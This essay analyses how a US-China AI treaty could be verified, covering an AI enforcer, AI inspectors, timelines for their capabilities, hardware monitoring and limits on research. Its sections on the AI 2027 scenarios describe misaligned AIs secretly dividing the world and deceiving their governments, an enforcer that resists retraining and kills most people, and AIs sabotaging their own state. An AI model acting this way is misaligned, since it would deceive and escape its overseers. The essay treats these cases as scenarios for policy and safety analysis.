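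The chips also have to resist tampering. A chip that runs only one AI needs some way to recognize it. It might check a digital signature on the model's weights and start only if the signature is valid. The owner would have the chip in its own buildings for years, where its best laboratories could attack it. Signs of tampering would help inspectors catch a government that was cheating in secret, but they wouldn't stop one that had decided to break the treaty openly.

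Each chip that the defector cracked would count twice, since the treaty would lose it and the defector would gain it. When the replacement is half complete, a country with a fivefold lead would have 2.5 units of computing power against the treaty's 3.5. If it cracked one in five of its new chips, each side would have 3.

A signature also needs a key, and whoever holds the key can approve a different AI. Each government could hold half of the key, so that repairing Consensus-1 would require both to agree. If they destroyed the key to prevent later changes, nobody could fix a mistake.

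### What the two designers could agree on

Two rival AIs would design Consensus-1, and each has a reason to look for the other's tricks. This should catch a flaw that favors one AI at the other's expense, but it won't catch a flaw that both want.

In the ending where the race continues, both AIs that design Consensus-1 are misaligned. The United States and China have filled their arsenals with new weapons on these AIs' advice. In 2029 the same AIs propose peace and say that Consensus-1 will want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. Officials hold a ceremony as the United States replaces the chips that ran Agent-5 and China replaces its own.

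The deal is a compromise, but it is between the two AIs, which would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both, and no other AI of similar ability is left with a reason to expose it. It waits until mid-2030, when it has covered much of the Earth with factories, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the hopeful ending, Safer-4 does what its makers intended, and only DeepCent-2 is misaligned. DeepCent-2 wants resources for its own research and would gladly trade away China to get them. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will even accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

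They then write a second treaty for the public, which gives both countries practically everything they want. The same AI enforces both agreements. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage its attempts, and a coup follows.

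Consensus-1 works as designed here, letting the two AIs make a deal even though they don't trust each other at all. But the Chinese government has never seen the terms that Consensus-1 reliably enforces, and still has to trust DeepCent-2 to tell it what they are.

The AIs have to communicate to design a successor together, so they can't be kept apart as two inspectors could be. People could carry proposals between the AIs instead of letting them talk directly, though a proposal might contain a hidden message. Or human engineers could design the successor, with the AIs only answering questions. That would be much slower, and it would require people to understand a system meant to control superintelligences.

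People could corrupt the design too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An official or engineer who planted such a loyalty in Consensus-1 could gain influence over both countries' hardware. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Consensus-1 would instead be a single AI running on nearly every important chip in both countries.

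### A treaty that nobody can amend

Appendix P allows for two kinds of enforcer. One pursues a compromise between the interests of both countries, as Consensus-1 claims to do in the ending where the race continues. The other obeys the text of a treaty, as in the hopeful ending. An AI that pursues the countries' interests could adapt to changed circumstances, but both governments would have to accept its opinion of what those interests are. An AI that obeys a text is more predictable, except in situations the text doesn't cover.

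Such situations would arise quickly under a treaty on AI. Suppose Consensus-1 enforces a limit of 10²⁶ operations on any training run, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model by two thirds each year. After ten years, a permitted run could produce a model that would have taken 59,000 times as much computation when the limit was set. Consensus-1 would still be enforcing the treaty as written, but the limit would no longer serve its purpose.

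*AI 2040* has the reverse problem. It lets governments change the rules as they go, but doesn't say how they would settle a disagreement. In its example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. Chinese regulators consider this safe. American regulators want to ban it, because they test a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could become dangerous afterward. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

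*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan as hardly a deal at all. Countries sign agreements largely to leave less to fight over later, and the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes serves that purpose. The essay argues that a procedure acceptable to both powers is unlikely, since neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but still considered an unstructured deal better than none.

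That seems fair as a comparison with today, but it wouldn't be good enough for an AI enforcer. Two leaders can argue until they compromise, whereas Consensus-1 needs a rule in advance for which decisions count. It could accept any amendment that both governments approve, but it would then have to judge whether an approval was genuine, for example after a coup or when an AI had talked one of the leaders into it. The two governments could also agree to turn the enforcer against their own citizens.

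Without amendments, the treaty could last an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals indefinitely. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors want other things. An AI doesn't have to age. It can store many copies of its original goals and compare them to catch errors. It can also restart an early version of itself and ask how that version would interpret a disputed clause.

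The three conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, provided most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They are discussing only what is technically possible and don't recommend it. Consensus-1 comes close to meeting their conditions, since it runs on most of the chips in the two strongest countries and resists retraining.

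An enforcer that lasted this long would keep a treaty from expiring as START did, but it would also keep enforcing any bad terms. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2's share of space depends on the bargaining position it held in one month of 2028.

The two countries could give the treaty an expiry date, but as it approached, each would want to be ready to race again. They would also have to keep some way of unlocking the chips, and a government that gained control of it could end the treaty early.

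### The later handover in AI 2040

For most of its agreement, *AI 2040* relies on people to enforce the rules through a threat it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are close to its rival's forces. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian troops move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China destroys its chips to keep the United States from taking them. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the threat is meant to punish defection and to let the world undo AI progress that has gone badly wrong. Consensus-1 provides no way to undo such progress.

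The critical essay gives reasons to doubt that people would use this threat sensibly. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but the evidence that an AI project is dangerous might be a majority opinion among experts who rarely agree. A government might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to that danger. For example, China might gain from destroying both countries' data centers if its economy depended less on AI than America's did.

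*AI 2040* ends with a handover that gives AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, mainly because of similar worries about people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dangers that remain late in the story, such as a broken deal or a nuclear war, come from humans doing bad things.

Consensus-1 comes after superintelligence, whereas the handover in *AI 2040* comes before superintelligence and doesn't commit governments to building it. Committing to build it would require a stricter standard of proof, and the Astral Codex Ten contributor thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. Superintelligence arrives soon after 2040 in the scenario only because that makes a better story.

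The hard part is deciding when the AIs are ready. They would need good judgment about values as well as technical skill. One author concedes in *AI 2040 Plan A* that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. A supplement, written for a plan with much less time, tries to define the least capable AI that people should hand over to. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says such an AI would at least have to be able to automate AI research and continue the technical work on safety, but calls the supplement's reasons for stopping at that level "pretty fuzzy".

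The slower plan reduces the risk of a secret bargain but doesn't eliminate it. Axios reports that the proposal would spread power across more companies and countries, so there would be many AIs with different makers at the handover. That makes it harder for two of them to divide the world between themselves. But each country or company might give its AIs its own values, and Astral Codex Ten expects the AIs to settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". If the bargaining is incomprehensible, governments will have to trust the AIs' account of what they agreed, as China did with DeepCent-2, though they would have a decade of evidence about whether the AIs were honest.

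## Would AI inspectors be ready before a treaty needs them?

In *AI 2040*, governments watch their AIs for about a decade before they rely on them completely. A treaty signed in the next few years would have to work without such a record. Whether an AI could inspect for it depends on three dates:

- the deadline, by which the treaty has to be in force to prevent the danger
- the capability date, when an AI can do the inspecting
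- the acceptance date, when both states have tested that AI and agreed to rely on it

A treaty can count on an AI inspector from the start only if the acceptance date comes before the deadline.

AI inspectors would probably have to be ready sooner than it seems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that states have to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, inspectors mainly have to look for forbidden training. Once such a model exists, just running a copy could cause a catastrophe, so inspectors would also have to check what data centers use their models for, which is much more intrusive.

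The same is true of an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts from 2025 with median dates for such an AI ranging from 2028 to 2033.

### An inspector nearly as able as what it inspects

Suppose a treaty forbids research into models that keep learning while in use. An inspector finds that a laboratory has trained 40 small models, each with a slightly different kind of memory. The laboratory says it was trying to save electricity. To judge that claim, the inspector has to work out what a good researcher would infer from the results and try next. An AI that could work this out could probably plan the next experiment itself, so it would be close to the AI that the treaty is meant to prevent.

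Time horizons give a rough idea of when such an AI might exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. The best one reported in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Judging a serious piece of research might take a skilled person a working month, or 160 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there is:

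log₂(160 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.7

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the recent doubling time of this horizon at 4.2 months. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after about 23 months, in spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, roughly the pace of METR's 50% horizon from 2019 to 2025, it would take 40 months.

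| Length of the inspector's task | Doublings from May 2026 | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 |
| A working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | Summer 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| A working month (160 hours) | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | September 2029 |
| A working year (1,920 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On the faster trend, an AI able to spend a month judging frontier research would arrive at about the same time as one able to do the research. If OpenAI misses its target, that wouldn't help an inspector much, because whatever delayed the researcher would probably delay the inspector too.

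These dates are more likely to be too early than too late. Inspection differs from the work METR measures, which is mostly software tasks in which nobody is trying to deceive the model. An 80% success rate is also low for an inspector. The best 50% horizon in May was at least 16 hours, about five times the 80% horizon. METR's method assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and on that curve a 95% success rate would take at least 2.7 more doublings of the horizon. That would move the faster date for a month of work from spring 2028 to early 2029.

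The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for a newer model in June but didn't consider them robust, and it doesn't seem to have published any for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI began releasing in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites OpenAI's own figures from that month, which show that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

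### Is judging research easier than doing it?

An examiner can often recognize a good proof that they could not have found. If the same is true of AI, it could be ready to inspect research before it can do the research. If an AI could judge work four times as long as any it could do itself, it would be ready two doublings early, which is eight months on the faster trend.

But the two states also need time to test the AI and agree on how to use it. If that takes 18 months, an eight-month head start is ten months too short. For the states to accept the AI before the automated researcher arrives, it would have to be able to judge work about 23 times as long as the work it can do itself (2^(18/4)). On the slower trend, about six times as long would be enough (2^(18/7)).

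By the same numbers, an inspector would quickly go out of date. If companies kept improving their models during the 18 months of tests, then by the time the states approved the inspector, the newest models it had to inspect would have time horizons 23 times as long as its own. The states could restart the tests with a newer inspector, but it would also be out of date by the time they approved it.

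A treaty can avoid this problem by stopping the race before the AI inspector is ready. In *AI 2040*, the two countries pause, then resume training larger models in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent model theft. *Plan A* doesn't treat that date as essential, because the countries could extend the pause if they weren't confident. They could also use the pause to test an AI inspector, since the models it had to examine would stay roughly the same during testing.

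But a strict halt would also stop development of the inspector. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, so after signing, nobody could train a much better inspector, and the states would have to choose one from the models that already existed. They could make an exception for training inspectors, but an AI trained to judge frontier research is almost exactly what the treaty prohibits, and each state would suspect the other of using the exception to build such an AI for itself.

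So the best time to sign depends on the treaty. If the parties plan to raise the ceiling together, as in *AI 2040*, they can sign early and add better inspectors as they go. If they want a lasting halt, they have to decide at the start whether existing models are good enough, or do without AI inspectors.

### What AI can speed up

AI might bring the acceptance date forward by doing some of the work. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can deliberately speed up useful applications of AI, including ones that help rivals coordinate, so that these applications arrive before the dangers they address. *Plan A* proposes doing this for its "silver bullet" technologies, and adds that developers should work on lie detectors openly so that no single company or government controls them.

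Much of the research on verification suits today's coding agents. They can write the programs that rerun samples of a data center's work, and they can search a design for security flaws. Developing faster zero-knowledge proofs is another good task for them, because experts can check the mathematics of a new method and anyone can time it.

The rest of the work would go more slowly. Suppose a crash program needs 24 months, with nine for research, design and software, and fifteen for making devices, installing them, testing them against attack and negotiating. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the program would still take about 16 months, and even if AI did that part instantly, it would take 15.

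#### Hardware

Monitoring data centers requires physical equipment, and the time needed to deploy it depends on whether it is separate from the AI chips or built into them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused effort. A new feature inside the chips would take several years to become common, because companies would have to design and make new chips and replace many old ones. AI could shorten the design work, but it couldn't add circuits to chips already installed in data centers.

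Cankaya avoids most of this delay by using parts that factories already produce, and aims for states to be able to deploy the system within weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that this is achievable. A state would have to fit the devices to every important data center without interrupting hospitals and companies for long, while the other state watched the installation.

#### Testing

The states also have to learn how the equipment fails. A mismatch between a record and its fingerprint could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a treaty could quickly collapse if the inspecting state treated every fault as a violation, and so wants the states to use testing to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them.

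Rare faults take a long time to show up. To be 95% confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm a year, engineers would have to run it for about three years without seeing one. They could instead get the same total running time from 36 copies in a month, which is a much better way to save time than having an AI think faster. But a month isn't long enough to reveal faults that appear only when parts wear out.

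AI would help attackers too. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the inspection equipment and practice attacking it in secret. An AI that finds flaws for the defenders could find the same flaws for an attacker. Each fix also changes the equipment, so the other state has to check it again.

#### Diplomacy

AI could draft treaty texts and look for compromises, but a government still has to decide whether to depend on a machine that its rival helped build. That decision would probably take longest for an AI inspector, since officials can't take a model's judgment apart the way they can a network tap. Scher and colleagues point out that states have usually built up arms control in stages. Their plan begins with confidence and transparency measures before reaching a full halt.

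### How long would a crash program take?

The AI Futures Project added a crash program to *AI 2040* so that the technology to verify the deal would exist in time. The program is called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American program to produce Covid vaccines in 2020. The vaccine program is an encouraging example, but it also shows the limits of faster research, because Moderna designed its vaccine within days while testing it took most of the year.

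Estimates of how long the real technology would take range from weeks to several years, mostly because they refer to different things.

| Source | What has to be ready | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Equipment that monitors licensed data centers | One to two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Monitoring devices separate from the chips | Perhaps several months |
| Harack and colleagues | New features inside the chips | Several years |
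| Harack and colleagues | Checks of data center rules on a large scale | A few years of intense work |
| Cankaya | A system made from existing kinds of parts | Weeks or months to deploy, as a goal |

These estimates cover only equipment and fixed programs, whose designers at least know what the finished product should do. An AI inspector would need the same equipment, so it could hardly be accepted before the dates in the table and would probably be accepted later.

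A one-year program would have to start by March 2027 to have the *AI 2040* equipment ready by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. A two-year program should have started in March 2026. If a treaty were signed in the middle of 2029, the two-year program could start as late as the middle of 2027, but that would leave no time for delays.

Starting early would be cheap compared with what companies spend on data centers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, after which verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. For a $10 billion site, that is $10 million to $100 million. Governments would lose some money if they bought the equipment and never signed a treaty, but if they decided in 2028 that they wanted a treaty and had no equipment, they would have to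 choose between an agreement they couldn't check and no agreement.

### What states could check without an AI inspector

A treaty doesn't need to wait for AI inspectors if its rules are simple enough. Harack and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement, asking which ones states could verify now and which ones they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
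|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips or knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The "yes" for data centers is more impressive because Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They still expect separate devices and a jointly guarded data center to be enough.

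However, the answer covers only rules that someone can turn into a test. Harack and colleagues leave the states to decide whether automatic checks are enough or people should step in, perhaps only when the automatic result is unclear. Suppose each data center provides a daily sample of 3,000 records, and the automatic checks are inconclusive for 1% of them. With 200 data centers, people would have to judge 6,000 records a day. If each record took an hour, that would require 750 inspectors working eight-hour days. Two large countries could afford this, but the host would have to let hundreds of foreigners read its secrets, which AI inspectors were supposed to make unnecessary.

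#### A treaty built around counting

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much a treaty could do with hardly any judgment by AI. It sorts training runs by size:

- Anyone may carry out a run of up to 10²² operations without permission.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Larger runs are forbidden.

States would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, spies and short-notice inspections, and then move them into monitored facilities. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) anywhere else. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips at first, because remote checks aren't good enough yet.

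Inspectors would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could do much of this without understanding the models' outputs. The United States and China would each be free to gather their own evidence, so neither would have to accept a neutral agency's findings.

The limit on small clusters would make a forbidden run slow. If 16 H100s each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and work at 40% of it, the cluster needs about 18 days for an allowed run of 10²² operations and almost five years for a forbidden run of 10²⁴. Someone could try to link many small clusters in secret, but would have to hide many purchases and connections.

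Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though they warn that progress in AI could make it less effective. Cankaya, who works at the same institute, expects that under more detailed rules, checking a total such as the number of operations used in training would be too weak to catch secret development. Such rules might require models to reason in readable text, allow companies to run only approved systems, or ban the use of AI for fraud or secret influence campaigns.

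Each view seems right for the kind of treaty it concerns. A cap on training is easier to check because inspectors can ignore what the model is for. But it forbids many harmless models and still allows harmful uses of models that already exist. States that want a more precise treaty have to accept harder inspections.

### Can anyone verify a limit on research?

Limits on research are the hardest part of the draft treaty to check, but the rest of the treaty depends on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no permission, would in a little over four years match what a forbidden run of 10²⁴ can do today.

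The small cluster of 16 H100s would become dangerous even sooner. With today's algorithms, it would need almost five years to complete a forbidden run. An equivalent run would take about 20 months after one year of algorithmic progress, and just over two months after three years. Inspectors could lower the limits each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

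Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, which is close to two years of normal progress. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar discovery. The draft therefore forbids research aimed at more capable general AI, along with research that would undermine the inspections.

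Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If there were 20,000 and each had a two-hour interview twice a year, about 50 full-time interviewers would be enough. Scale is therefore not a good reason to use AI for the interviews, though it is for checking millions of chips.

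An interview proves very little. A researcher may have an idea on a walk, write it down at home and test it on a cluster small enough to be legal. If she tells the interviewer she has worked on medical imaging all year, there may be no record showing otherwise. A reliable lie detector would help a great deal, but nobody has built one yet.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting forbidden research in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues would let developers use only approved methods in these runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. A program can check whether the code matches an approved version, but developers change their code constantly, and someone has to decide whether each change is a repair or a new method in disguise. Only an expert in frontier research could tell, which is the same problem inspectors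 face with the 40 small models.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted strict limits on what researchers may share, enforced with security clearances and criminal penalties. Someone replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. This is a strong objection, because a treaty will probably need public support to last, and secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice violations.

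Inspectors might be able to leave researchers alone if most discoveries depend on large experiments. Another commenter in the same discussion believed that about 90% of algorithmic progress does. If chip limits stopped that 90% and didn't affect the other 10%, algorithms would become about 12% more efficient each year instead of three times as efficient. A hundredfold gain would then take about 42 years instead of four, so a treaty could last a long time without anyone policing research.

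However, the figure is a commenter's claim, and *Plan A* lists the effect of limiting large experiments among the questions researchers still need to answer. This may be the most useful question to settle before anyone drafts a treaty. Inspectors can keep counting chips if progress depends on large experiments, but otherwise the states may need an AI inspector that understands research, and would need it soon.

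### How far have preparations come?

By October 2026, researchers had separately tested several parts of an inspection, including sealed evaluations of real models and AI auditors for simple tasks. Nobody had combined them in a working data center and let a determined opponent attack the combined system.

Early tests have revealed practical problems. When the engineering firm Amodo Design tried to prove that it had wiped the memory of a rack of servers, the process apparently took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour. Problems like this are much easier to fix now than in the month before a treaty takes effect.

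*Plan A* reports that work has begun on part of what it calls inference-only retrofits, but that more is needed. These changes to a data center let its chips run AI models but not train large ones. They would probably be the most useful equipment to finish first, since they would let companies keep selling AI services during a pause and don't require an AI to judge anything.

Cankaya says that a lack of staff and of a shared vision is also holding the field back. Cankaya asks cybersecurity experts how much secret computing would be enough to matter, and how two states could settle whether a fault was an accident. The states would need to agree on answers to both questions before an inspector's report could have any consequences.

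There doesn't seem to be a published total for what governments and donors spend on this work. The Astral Codex Ten contributor has recommended grants to organizations building the monitoring technology, and the *Plan A* team is considering prizes for follow-up research. These are useful, but they fall far short of the billions of dollars the first equipment might cost.

IFP, an American think tank, makes more ambitious recommendations to the US government. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, provide hardware for testing and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing without a rival's help.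 The verifiable data center would probably do the most to bring the acceptance date forward, because engineers could see how the parts work together and China could eventually send people to look for flaws.

Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue in September 2026, and the next exchange is due by November, according to Reuters. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, talks like these would come near the beginning, with years of work left before a halt.

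Harack and colleagues recommend that governments create opportunities for researchers from different countries to discuss verification before officials are ready to negotiate. They also advise states to keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit without seeing it. A government could plan for this separation now without trusting any other country, and it would be much harder to achieve once the data centers were built.
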